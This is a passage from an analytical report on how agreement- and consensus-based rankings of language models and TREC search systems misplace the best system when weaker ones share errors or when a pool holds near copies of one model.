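The formula estimates the perfect model's accuracy at 74% and that of a model with a true accuracy of 72% at 98%. Weights based on these estimates would help M1 and M2 win later votes too.

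The numbers in the example are not a delicate balance. Let b be the number of questions that M1 and M2 both get right, x the number that only M1 of the two gets right, y the number that only M2 gets right, and s the number on which they give the same wrong answer. Because L is always right, the three agreement counts are

- M1 and M2: b + s
- L and M1: b + x
- L and M2: b + y

M1 and M2 both reject L whenever their shared errors (s) outnumber both the questions that M1 alone gets right (x) and those that M2 alone gets right (y). In the example, s is 25, and the other two counts are only 4 and 2.

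Leaderboard data contain at least one pair of models with which the triplet rule would be certain to drop a perfect model. Kim and colleagues found that two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, are near copies. Both miss about 22% of all questions, and they give the same wrong answer to practically all of these. They agree on more than 99.8% of questions overall, whereas a perfect model would agree with each of them on only about 78%.

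For less similar models, the result depends on how often they miss the same questions. If M1 and M2 missed questions independently, they would both miss only 8.4% of the questions, and each would be right alone on about 20%. L would then be safe even if every joint miss produced the same wrong answer.

More generally, let e be the error rate of the less accurate of the two, and let f be the fraction of its errors that fall on questions the other model also misses. When both are wrong, they give the same answer with probability h. Their shared errors then make up a share hfe of all questions, while the more accurate of the two is right alone on a share (1 − f)e. L loses if hf > 1 − f, which means

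f > 1/(1 + h).

If joint misses always coincide, L loses when more than half of the weaker model's errors are joint misses. With HELM's average of h = 0.60, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

The error rate e cancels out of this condition, so having better models in the pool doesn't by itself keep the best one ranked first. Two models with 97% accuracy can outvote a perfect model just as two with 72% can, if enough of their errors are the same. Kim and colleagues also found that errors coincide more often among more accurate models. But the mistake would matter less with the 97% models, because the ranker would choose a model three points worse than the best one instead of 28 points worse.

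Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings will be poor if wrong answers are highly correlated, so they recommend the method for tasks with many possible responses. A large range of responses removes accidental matches, but it does little about traps like the one with the car, or about a misconception that both models have learned. The example doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem's condition would require M1 and M2 to share errors on fewer than 2% of the questions, and they share them on 25%.

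### Lost credit and inverted order

A model always loses credit when it is the only one to answer a question correctly. Whether it also drops in rank depends mainly on how the other models answer that question. Suppose M1 and M2 miss the same 26 questions as before but never give the same wrong answer. The table compares the two versions of the example.

| | True accuracy | Average agreement, errors scatter | Average agreement, errors coincide | Three-respondent estimate, errors scatter | Three-respondent estimate, errors coincide |
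|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| M1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| M2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.815 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

L has the same average agreement in both versions, because its answers match another model's only where both are right. With scattered errors, M1 and M2 gain no agreement on the questions they miss, and all three models are in the right order. But L's lead over M1 has shrunk from 28 points to one, and noise on 100 questions could easily hide a lead that small. With coinciding errors, M1 and M2 each gain 12.5 points, and L drops to last place.

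Coinciding errors hurt the leading model more than scattered ones do, as a single question shows. Suppose the leader is right and a rival is wrong. Scoring against an answer key adds one point to the leader's lead. If the errors are scattered and the consensus scheme credits neither model, the lead stays the same, which leaves it one point smaller than under the answer key. If the rival's wrong answer is the consensus, the lead shrinks by one point, which leaves it two points smaller than under the key.

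The distinction matters in practice because a larger sample of questions helps only a leader that is still slightly ahead.

Scattered errors can also change the order, but only when the most accurate model isn't the best on ordinary questions. If the perfect model in the first example were replaced by one that is right on 74 of the 80 ordinary questions and 18 of the 20 hard ones, the new model's accuracy would be 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the typical model. But if wrong answers scattered on all the hard questions, no model would get credit for those, and the new model would score 0.74 to the typical model's 0.76. The hard questions would drop out rather than count against the better model, and the typical model would narrowly win on the ordinary ones.

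Consensus scoring is also sensitive to small coincidences when most answers scatter. Suppose that in a pool of ten models, one is right, seven give seven different wrong answers, and two happen to give the same wrong answer. Those two votes form the consensus, so both models get full credit for the question. Average agreement would give each only 1/9.

### Adding near copies to the pool

Both examples depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a second copy of L to the three-model example raises L's average agreement to 0.81, ahead of M1 at 0.79 and M2 at 0.78. L, the perfect model, now ranks first, although no model's answers have changed and the ranker has no new information about the questions.

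A developer could do the same for a bad model. If a pool of n models already contains a model with average agreement S, adding k exact copies raises its score to

((n − 1)S + k)/(n − 1 + k),

which approaches 1 as k grows. The copies count as other models that agree with it on everything. Here is what happens to the five-model pool used earlier, with four options per question and independent errors, when someone adds copies of the worst model.

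| | True accuracy | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.553 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.562 | 0.536 | 0.519 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.520 | 0.496 | 0.480 |
| Model 4 | 0.60 | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.437 |
| Model 5 and its copies | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.533 | 0.611 |

Adding one copy of the worst model moves it from last place to just behind model 2, and adding two puts it first. Consensus scoring has the same weakness. With two copies added, the model and its copies have three identical votes out of seven. They lose a question outright only if all four other models agree on a different answer.

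Leaderboards based on human votes have a similar problem. On Arena, users compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for one. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can improve its best rank there by submitting clones of its model. Scores on Arena are close together (the top model won only 58% of comparisons against the 20th), so luck affects rank. Each clone gets its own random sample of votes, and the developer benefits from whichever does best. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to manipulate such rankings, including adding irrelevant models. Each can move a model up by as many as 15 to 20 places.

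Copies gain for a different reason in an agreement ranking. The cloning advantage that Hays and colleagues describe would disappear with unlimited votes, but copies in an agreement ranking raise one another's scores however many questions there are. Hays and colleagues' remedy would not help either. They ask each developer to rank its own models, and if the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all get the lowest of their scores. Exact copies have the same inflated score, so giving them all the lowest score would change nothing.

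A pool can be lopsided without anyone cheating. A ranker who collects all available models may include six versions from one family and one from another. Even a pool without obvious duplicates can contain fewer independent judgments than models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their main set of ten judge models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, because the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21.

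### Nikolaou's result for trained classifiers

A very similar formula appears in work on choosing between machine-learning methods. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, considers candidates such as decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour rules when many of the labels are wrong. He trains each candidate several times on different samples and takes the class it predicts most often for each input. The consensus is the most common of these predictions across all candidates. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the class that is truly most likely, serves as the answer key.

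Let δ be the share of inputs on which the consensus is wrong. In this report's notation, Nikolaou's result for two classes is

C_i = a_i − δ + 2w_i.

The two-class result is a special case of the consensus-score identity. With only two classes, a candidate that doesn't repeat a consensus error must be right, so u_i = δ − w_i. Each shared error makes a difference of two, because the candidate gains credit and avoids a loss. Nikolaou writes that "conforming to a biased majority is rewarded". With more than two answers, a model can also give a different wrong answer from the consensus, so the general identity keeps u_i and w_i separate.

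He also proves, for any number of classes, that a candidate's consensus score differs from its accuracy by at most δ, so the top-scoring candidate is at most 2δ less accurate than the best one. In the first example δ is 0.20, which limits the gap to 40 points, and the actual gap was 24.

A ranker without an answer key can't measure δ, but Nikolaou also shows that δ is at most twice the pool's average error rate. The right answer wins the vote whenever more than half the candidates give it, so the consensus is wrong only when at least half of them are wrong. The proof also holds for language models if each question has one correct answer and each model has one vote. However, the limit is loose. For a pool with an average accuracy of 95%, the consensus could be wrong on up to 10% of questions, and the model with the highest agreement score could be up to 20 points less accurate than the best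 model. Using the limit also requires getting the average accuracy from another source.

Nikolaou tested what happens when part of the pool shares a bias. His synthetic task had a curved boundary between two classes. Nine of the 18 candidates were linear methods, which can only draw a straight boundary and so tend to be wrong in the same places. The other nine were more varied. He drew pools of 12 from these candidates and selected the one with the best consensus score, adjusted for how much its predictions changed between training samples.

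When linear methods made up at most a quarter of the pool, the selected candidate's error rate was on average 0.3 percentage points above the best candidate's. When they made up half, the gap was 4.9 points, and the consensus error rose from 8.0% to 14.8%. So the method worked well at first but failed rather suddenly once the linear methods, which share a bias, had about as many votes as all the other candidates together.

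As a remedy, Nikolaou groups candidates that disagree on less than about 5% of inputs and gives each group one vote. This reduced the gap to 0.9 points when half the pool was linear. When two thirds or more of the pool was linear, the gap was still between 2.2 and 3.2 points.

The grouping would be harder to use on language models. Two independent models with 98% accuracy disagree on at most 4% of questions, so on an easy benchmark the rule would merge them just because both are usually right. M1 and M2 in the second example disagree on 7%, so the rule would keep them separate and they would still outvote L. A higher threshold would merge them, but that would leave only two voters and no majority.

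Grouping cannot help if every candidate has the same bias. In another test, Nikolaou changed training labels from one class to the other but never the reverse. All the candidates learned a boundary shifted in the same direction, and as he changed more labels, the gap between the selected candidate and the best one grew from 0.3 to 7.0 points. At the highest noise level, choosing by held-out labels with the same noise also failed, with a gap of 5.1 points. The closest equivalent for language models might be a mistake common in the text they all learn from, where a model that avoided the mistake would be the only one to lose credit.

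## The same bias in the evaluation of search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines ran into this bias more than twenty years ago, when they looked for a way to avoid the cost of an answer key. Their main test is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US standards institute NIST organises. All teams get the same documents and the same topics, usually 50, each describing what somebody wants to find. For each topic, a team's system returns a ranked list of usually 1,000 documents. At TREC, the complete set of lists is called a run, and a team can submit several runs.

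The answer key is a set of relevance judgements. Nobody could read half a million documents for every topic, so the organisers gather the top 100 documents from the submitted runs into a document pool, and a human assessor decides which are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Even so, TREC-8 took 86,830 judgements for 50 topics, according to Pavlu, Rajput and colleagues in *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections*.

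TREC usually ranks runs by mean average precision. Precision at a given rank is the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant. A run's average precision for a topic is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of all the relevant documents, with a zero for each one the run missed. The run's score is the mean of its average precision over all topics.

### Labelling documents at random

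Two assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, but TREC's ranking of systems hardly changes when one assessor's judgements replace the other's. *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan, 2001) went further and replaced the assessor's judgements with a random choice of which documents to count as relevant.

1. For each topic, gather the top 100 documents from the runs. In one variant, a document that x runs returned goes into the document pool x times.
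2. Decide how many documents to call relevant, using the mean and spread of the numbers in the real judgements.
3. Draw that many documents at random and label them relevant.
4. Score every run against these labels.
5. Repeat the draw 50 times and average each run's scores.

The resulting order agreed moderately well with the official one, which is surprising because the labels involved no judgement. On five TREC data sets, the version that other researchers later re-examined had a Kendall's tau between 0.39 and 0.52, so it put about 70% to 76% of pairs of runs in the right order. But the method failed at the top of the ranking. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls that with random judgements "the best systems look like the worst systems".

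### Popularity and performance

Aslam and Savell gave the explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (2003). They suspected that the random labels reward a run for returning the same documents as other runs. An invented example with one topic and five systems illustrates this. Documents 1, 2, 6 and 7 are relevant, and duplicates stay in the document pool.

| System | Documents returned | Share relevant | Average overlap | Chance that one draw picks a document it returned |
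|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Four systems return document 1, so the draw is four times as likely to pick it as document 6, which only system 4 returns. System 4 is perfect but ranks fourth. Removing duplicates gives each document the same chance of being picked, but a run still gets extra labels if the lower part of its list contains documents from other runs' top 100s.

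The overlap column uses Aslam and Savell's measure. If R_i is the set of documents that system i returns, the overlap of systems i and j is

|R_i ∩ R_j| / |R_i ∪ R_j|,

the number of documents they have in common divided by the number that at least one of them returns. A system's score is its average overlap with the n − 1 others, much like the average-agreement score for language models. Aslam and Savell used this score to rank the runs on the same five data sets and compared the results with those of the 2001 method.

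| Data set | Tau, overlap and official order | Tau, random labels and official order | Tau, overlap and random labels | Correlation of the two methods' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| TREC-5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| TREC-6 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| TREC-7 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| TREC-8 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The two methods agree with each other far better than either agrees with the official ranking. Their scores match especially closely for the best systems, so both methods make the same mistake there. Aslam and Savell call this a "tyranny of the masses", in which the best systems lose credit for doing something different from the ordinary ones. They conclude that both methods measure popularity rather than performance.

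That wording is a little too strong, because a tau of 0.40 to 0.58 means that the more popular run was also the better one in 70% to 79% of pairs, so popularity partly predicts performance. Aslam and Savell attribute this to "good faith", the assumption that the systems' behaviour is positively correlated with ideal retrieval. The assumption can hold for a group of systems as a whole and still fail for the one that searches best. Aslam and Savell therefore suggest treating the overlap score as a measure of the bias that an evaluation has to overcome, and recommend methods that need only a few human judgements.

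### One run per team

Part of the problem may be that a team's runs tend to resemble one another, which raises their overlap for reasons unrelated to quality. Spoerri (2007), in *Using the structure of overlap between search results to rank retrieval systems*, therefore kept only one run per team. He sorted the systems into random groups of five, with each system in five groups, and measured the share of each system's documents that no other system in its group had returned. A low share counted in the system's favour. In a variant, he subtracted the share of documents that all five had returned.

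Ranking search engines by agreement relies on the familiar assumption that systems tend to agree on right answers but make different mistakes. In Spoerri's TREC-8 data, almost 20% of the documents returned by each of the five best systems appeared in no other system's results, compared with roughly 70% for the five worst.

Spoerri measured success with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same systems and is 1 when they are identical. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.96 across four TREC data sets. The method no longer ranked the best systems among the worst, but it mixed up the order within the top ten. Those ten were a large share of the systems, since the data sets had only 18 to 35 each.

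Much of Spoerri's success probably came from how he selected runs. He took each team's best run, which he could identify only with the official judgements. He argues that any of a team's runs would have worked. But he also used only automatic runs, which a system produces without human help, and so excluded the runs that had caused the most trouble.

### Sixteen kinds of search task

*A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010) repeated the comparison on sixteen TREC data sets, with all available runs included. Spoerri's method beat the 2001 method of random labels on only three of them. The random labels did best overall, with a tau between 0.44 and 0.74. Labeling a small fixed percentage of documents as relevant, rather than the true number, made little difference, so the random method hardly depends on knowing that number.

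The last column of the table shows the rank of the truly best run under the random labels. In a manual run, people helped, for example by rewriting queries or judging documents.

| Task | Runs | Tau | Best run | Its estimated place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6, general search | 73 | 0.44 | Manual | 57 |
| TREC-7, general search | 103 | 0.47 | Manual | 74 |
| TREC-8, general search | 129 | 0.54 | Manual | 113 |
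| TREC-9, general search | 105 | 0.68 | Manual | 76 |
| TREC-10, general search | 97 | 0.64 | Manual | 83 |
| Terabyte 2004 | 70 | 0.71 | Automatic | 30 |
| Terabyte 2005 | 58 | 0.66 | Automatic | 32 |
| Terabyte 2006 | 80 | 0.52 | Automatic | 20 |
| Cross-language 2001 | 47 | 0.70 | Automatic | 2 |
| Named pages 2002 | 70 | 0.69 | Automatic | 17 |
| Enterprise discussions 2005 | 57 | 0.67 | Automatic | 1 |
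| Enterprise experts 2005 | 37 | 0.48 | Automatic | 10 |
| Blogs 2006 | 56 | 0.52 | Automatic | 5 |
| Genomics 2007 | 66 | 0.56 | Manual | 1 |
| Legal 2007 | 68 | 0.74 | Manual | 4 |
| Relevance feedback 2008 | 117 | 0.56 | Manual | 65 |

Tau barely indicates here whether the method ranks the best run first. It is nearly the same for TREC-8 and the genomics task, but the method ranked the best run 113th on TREC-8 and first on the genomics task.

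Hauff and colleagues conclude that the misplacement depends on how much people contributed to the best run. For the best TREC-6 run, four assessors had spent more than 100 hours judging documents. Such a run is partly a human search, so it isn't surprising that it retrieved different documents from ordinary software. In the genomics task, people had only reformulated the queries. The best runs in the relevance feedback task also used human judgements, as the task required.

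This explains the worst cases but not all of them. The best runs in the three Terabyte tasks, which used a much larger document collection, were automatic, but the method still ranked them 20th, 30th and 32nd. In 2005, it ranked the best run below the middle of the field. The method found the best system on only two of the sixteen data sets, although Hauff and colleagues are right that methods of this kind can find it.

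They also looked at individual topics, and on TREC-6 tau ranged from −0.11 for the worst topic to 0.82 for the best. Using the official judgements to choose a subset of topics raised tau on every data set, by 26% on average. To choose without judgements, they took the ten topics on which the systems' results differed least, expecting these to be easy topics where popular documents are relevant. This improved the ranking on nine of the sixteen data sets and made it worse on the other seven. It also makes the best systems harder to rank, since an excellent system's advantage on hard topics is lost if those topics are removed.

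An alternative is to reverse the bias by taking the supposedly relevant documents only from the systems least like the average, as Nuray and Can proposed. Hauff and colleagues found that the results varied widely between data sets and noted that a system unlike the average may be either very good or very bad.

### When no system is truly novel

Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, tested most of these methods on two TREC tasks and on three from NTCIR, a similar series of evaluations with Japanese and Chinese documents. They found that simply sorting the documents by how many runs returned them, and treating the top 30% as relevant, works as well as anything else. With average precision as the measure, this method's tau averaged 0.73, compared with 0.74 for random labels and 0.68 for Aslam and Savell's overlap. Nuray and Can's selection of unusual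 systems lowered tau from 0.73 to 0.51. Spoerri's method averaged 0.43 when ranking teams, and its tau was zero on one Chinese data set.

Sakai and Lin saw no serious underestimation of the best runs. They suggest that their data may contain no truly novel runs, in which case a majority vote is good enough. They also hypothesize that the method works better once a task is mature and the teams have adopted similar techniques. If so, the bias would be worst in new tasks, where somebody has just found a better approach.

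Their figures give some reason for caution about the top ranks. Besides ordinary tau, they report a version that gives more weight to errors near the top, and they say that a value much lower than ordinary tau indicates that the top ranks are quite inaccurate. For the plain count, the weighted version averaged 0.58, compared with 0.73 for ordinary tau. On the two TREC tasks, which test systems on difficult topics, it was only 0.40 and 0.45.

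The count also did better on NTCIR (a tau of 0.80 to 0.86) than on TREC (0.56 and 0.64). This may be because NTCIR's assessors first see the documents that many runs returned, while TREC's assessors see documents sorted by identification number. If the NTCIR order influences the assessors, the official ranking itself favours runs that return popular documents. Sakai and Lin treat this as an open question. On TREC, where the order couldn't have had this effect, they also found that documents returned by many runs were more likely to be relevant.

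They wanted a provisional ranking to help NTCIR participants plan experiments while waiting for official results, which had once taken four months. A ranking that misplaces the best system is acceptable for that purpose, because the official one will correct it.

### Ten classifiers and a bad outlier

Jung and Lease studied the same question using yes/no labels instead of search results, and these labels are closer to a language model's answers. Ten teams at TREC 2011 had built classifiers that labelled 16,758 examples as relevant or not, and NIST judgements were available for 1,000 test examples. Jung and Lease compared four ways of scoring the classifiers without those judgements. One, the round-robin, uses each classifier's labels in turn as the key for the other nine. When the measure is accuracy, this gives the average-agreement score. Another, sampling, picks a random classifier's label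 for each example. A third forms a single key by majority vote.

Expectation maximization also forms a single answer key. It works much like the iterative weighted vote for language models, but it separately estimates how often each classifier calls relevant documents irrelevant and how often it calls irrelevant documents relevant.

On a separate validation set, the two simpler methods, round-robin and sampling, ranked the classifiers by accuracy significantly better than the other two. On the test examples, Jung and Lease compared sampling with expectation maximization on four measures. Precision here is the share of a classifier's "relevant" labels that are right, recall is the share of relevant documents it finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant documents it rejects.

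| Measure | Score correlation, expectation maximization | Score correlation, sampling | Tau, expectation maximization | Tau, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Specificity | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The score correlations are high except for specificity, but they depend heavily on one classifier, C8. Its recall was 0.14, while the other nine had recalls between 0.75 and 0.91. Even if the estimated recalls of those nine had the right spread but were otherwise unrelated to the true values, the correlation would still be 0.94 as long as the method got C8's distance from the others right. C8 did not stand out on specificity, where it tied for second, and the correlation there was much lower.

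Jung and Lease describe the estimates for outlying classifiers as "surprisingly accurate". Expectation maximization correctly placed C8 last on accuracy, precision and recall, and it placed C5, the worst on specificity, second to last. It also put the top three for recall in the right order. But it placed the best classifier for specificity fourth and the second best tenth, and it placed the best for precision fourth or fifth (their table and text disagree).

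In the TREC search results, by contrast, the outlier was the worst classifier, C8. Its accuracy was 0.37, and its overlap with the other classifiers never exceeded 0.13. The top five were statistically tied, with accuracies between 0.68 and 0.70. Before looking at the expert labels, Jung and Lease wrote that C8 could be far better or far worse than the rest, though intuitively it seemed worse. They were right, but the method would have ranked C8 last either way. If every expert label were reversed, C8 would be the best classifier, with an accuracy of 0.63, but the method would still rank it last because the ten classifiers' outputs would be the same.

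### Can a system beat its own reference?

Soboroff's 2024 article warns against using language models to write relevance judgements, but he applies its main argument to every comparison with a "gold standard". The relevance judgements would get a perfect score if they were submitted as a run. A system that searches better than the assessor must differ from them, perhaps by finding a relevant document that the assessor missed. Each difference counts as an error, so the better system scores below perfect. Soboroff infers that judgements from a language model can't measure anything better than that model, and that a stronger new model would score worse than the old one. He also calls superhuman benchmark results "measurement error".

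For questions with one correct answer, errors in the answer key limit a perfect model's score, but that score can still be the highest. If a four-option key is right on 95 of 100 questions, a perfect model scores 95, while a rival that is 90% accurate and errs independently of the key would score about 86. As the consensus-score identity implies, the perfect model falls behind only if the rival repeats enough of the key's errors. A stronger new model is therefore most at risk of ranking below older models when those models also supplied the key, because the key then contains their errors.

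The claim about superhuman results is also too strong. A benchmark's human score usually comes from marking people's answers against the key. Soboroff notes that a second assessor, scored like a system, would not get a perfect score. A model can therefore outscore that assessor and still score below 100%.

Search also has difficulties that single-answer questions lack. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so a perfect score means agreeing with one assessor. A topic can also have many relevant documents (between 33 and 170 on average in Sakai and Lin's data), and a system may find good ones that nobody has judged. For a question such as "What are the prime factors of 8,633?", the key can be right, and then no model can be better than it. The person who wrote the question may have multiplied 89 by 97, which is much easier than finding the factors.

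Soboroff allows that a reference can still measure a stronger system if its maker had information that the system lacks, such as human judgements on the same topics. He also expects relevance information combined from many systems to outperform any one of them. When that information consists only of votes, whether it does so depends on which systems vote. The majority labels of Jung and Lease's ten classifiers were right 69.1% of the time, nearly as often as the best classifier, at 70%. On TREC-6, the best run drew on 100 hours of human judgement that the other runs lacked, yet it ranked 57th out of 73 under random labels drawn from all the runs.

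## How far consensus tracks accuracy in language models

Only a few studies of language models report both how often each model matches the consensus and how often it is right. The correlation between the two ranges from almost perfect to none.

### Four models read an eye chart

The best result comes from *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, which tested whether chatbots can tell which way a letter E is pointing. Eye tests use charts of rotated Es for patients who can't read the Roman alphabet. The study ran Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, each in fast and thinking modes, on six such charts with 61 symbols each. On four charts all the Es point the same way (up, down, left or right), and on the other two the directions vary.

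The eight combinations of model and mode had accuracies between 43.0% and 97.0%. The consensus was the most common answer across all models, modes and the people who ran the tests. Across the eight combinations, agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy.

The consensus-score identity predicts a result like this whenever the consensus is nearly always right, because the score then almost equals accuracy. In fast mode, GPT matched the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, Grok matched it on 67.7% and was right on 64.1%, and Gemini matched it on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

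The correlation is slightly too high because each combination's own outputs count toward the consensus used to score it. Accuracies differ by up to 54 points, so leaving each model out of its own consensus probably wouldn't change the order much.

A bigger reservation is that the pool effectively answered only a small set of questions. The researchers collected 50,420 judgements, but the models usually gave one direction for every symbol on a uniform chart, so each of those charts is closer to one question than to 61. The consensus was right on most of the questions in this small set.

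The chart with all Es pointing up was the hardest. GPT in both modes and Grok in thinking mode read it almost perfectly, while Grok in fast mode got 64% correct. Claude and Gemini scored between 0% and 35%. If each combination of model and mode had one vote, only about half the votes on this chart would be correct. The correct answer could still win because the wrong votes were split. Claude mostly read "up" as "down", while Gemini's wrong answers were mostly "right".

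On the chart where all the Es point right, consensus and accuracy could agree for the wrong reason, according to the study. Grok in fast mode and Gemini in both modes tend to answer "right" when they misread a symbol, so the consensus could be correct even if the models couldn't see which way the letters pointed. But an answer key has the same weakness, since it also gives full marks to a model that always answers "right". The shared bias would only distort a ranking on charts where "right" is the wrong answer and most of the models give it anyway.

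Agreement can also expose a member of the pool that is producing noise. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses it this way in EnsembleLink, a program that finds records of the same person, organisation or place in two datasets. Four scoring methods each pick the likeliest match, and each method's weight is the square of the share of its picks that match the consensus. A method that matches the consensus 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.81, and one that matches it 30% of the time gets 0.09. When the program compares names in different scripts without transliterating them, the two methods that compare characters give nearly random scores. They lose most of their weight, and accuracy hardly falls. The same rule would also reduce the weight of a method that was often right when the others were wrong.

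### Eleven models on four labelling tasks

De-Marcos and colleagues tested a larger pool. It had 11 small and medium-sized models from six developers, all available in December 2025 and run with little or no reasoning. The models labelled 1,000 texts from each of four public datasets:

- AG News: sort news items into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech.
- IMDb: decide whether a film review is positive or negative.
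- DBpedia-14: sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as companies, plants and albums.
- SciCite: decide whether a scientific paper cites another for background, for a method or for a result. The models did this task twice, once with definitions of the labels and once with only their names.

The paper reports each model's consensus score and its accuracy against the human labels, but doesn't correlate the two. The last four columns below are calculated from the paper's numbers. C_i − a_i is the consensus score minus accuracy, and both ranges are in percentage points.

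| Task | Accuracy of the consensus | Range of accuracy | Range of C_i − a_i | Spearman correlation of C_i and a_i | Consensus rank of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 98.5% | 10.2 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 2 (tied) |
| IMDb | 95.2% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.85 | 2 |
| AG News | 87.4% | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.01 | 10 |
| SciCite, with definitions | 78.4% | 21.7 | 11.4 | 0.77 | 1 |
| SciCite, names only | 74.9% | 22.5 | 12.3 | 0.93 | 1 |

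On AG News, the consensus ranking has no relation to the ranking by accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the eleven models, at 91.3%, but came tenth in the consensus ranking. Grok 4.1 Fast came first with an accuracy of 86.2%.

The identity C_i − a_i = w_i − u_i explains how this happened. The consensus was wrong on about 126 of the 1,000 texts. Grok's score exceeded its accuracy by 112 texts, so it must have repeated at least 112 of those errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score exceeded its accuracy by only 23 texts.

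Gemini was right on about 913 texts and the consensus on 874. The two disagreed on 64 texts, so Gemini must have been right on at least 39 of those. The consensus score counted these correct answers against Gemini.

An answer counts as right here if it matches the dataset's label, and de-Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that such labels contain errors. AG News has also been public since 2015, and a model that had memorized some of its labels would show the same pattern without being better at sorting news.

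The paper's reliability check would not have revealed the problem with AG News. The check uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that equals 1 when all raters always agree, and treats values above 0.8 as a sign of reliable labels. Alpha was 0.902 on AG News but only 0.681 and 0.568 on the two versions of SciCite, where the model rankings were much better.

Alpha ranks the five conditions in exactly the same order as the consensus's accuracy, so it indicates which tasks are easy for the pool. But this ranking of tasks is little evidence that the same agreement will rank the models correctly.

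The range of the models' accuracies compared with the range of C_i − a_i is a better guide. On DBpedia-14, the accuracy range is almost eight times as wide, so consensus errors can barely change the models' order. On AG News, the two ranges are equal. The SciCite consensus is wrong more often than the AG News one, but the models' accuracies are spread more than twice as widely, and the best model still ranks first. A ranker without an answer key can't compute either range, since both depend on accuracy.

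Three weak models with accuracies of about 90% also raise the IMDb correlation considerably. Among the other eight, whose accuracies range from 93.9% to 96.1%, the correlation falls to 0.62. Many of the differences in accuracy among these eight are too small to measure reliably with 1,000 reviews.

### When the instructions cause the shared error

The models in a pool can also make the same mistake because they all received the same bad instruction. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 300 comments on Nepali YouTube videos about migration for the commenter's stance, motive, values and mood. Three native speakers labelled the same comments and judged that 116 took no stance on migration.

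The researchers collected the models' labels in three ways. In the table below, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among the three models, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement. The other columns give each model's macro-F1 against the human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F-measures of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Method | Kappa | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
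|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches in a chat window, labels required | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| One comment at a time, labels required | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| One comment at a time, "no persona" allowed | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With the first method, the models scored badly and hardly agreed, so their low agreement correctly indicated poor performance. With the second method, they agreed with one another more than the native speakers did (0.72 against 0.55) but still scored below 0.5, so their high agreement was misleading. They had to describe a stance even in the 116 comments that had none, so their consensus was certain to be wrong on 39% of the sample. Allowing them to abstain lowered their agreement slightly and raised their scores a lot.

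This shared error is serious for anyone using the labels, but it does less harm to a ranking. All three models got the same 116 comments wrong. On comments where the native speakers saw a stance, the models scored between 0.83 and 0.86 even with the second method. The consensus would overstate every model's accuracy, and the models' order would depend mostly on the remaining comments and partly on which wrong labels matched by chance.

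Of the three models Nyachhyon and colleagues scored, Claude came first with the first method and last with the other two methods, so the true order can depend on how the task is set up. They did not rank the models by consensus, and a pool of three would be a weak test of it.

### Agreement within a model and between families

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mainly examines how often a model agrees with itself. In a graduate course, 53 participants tested versions of GPT-4.1 on science questions from GPQA and competition problems from AIME, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on only 48% of questions, and mini's on 52%.

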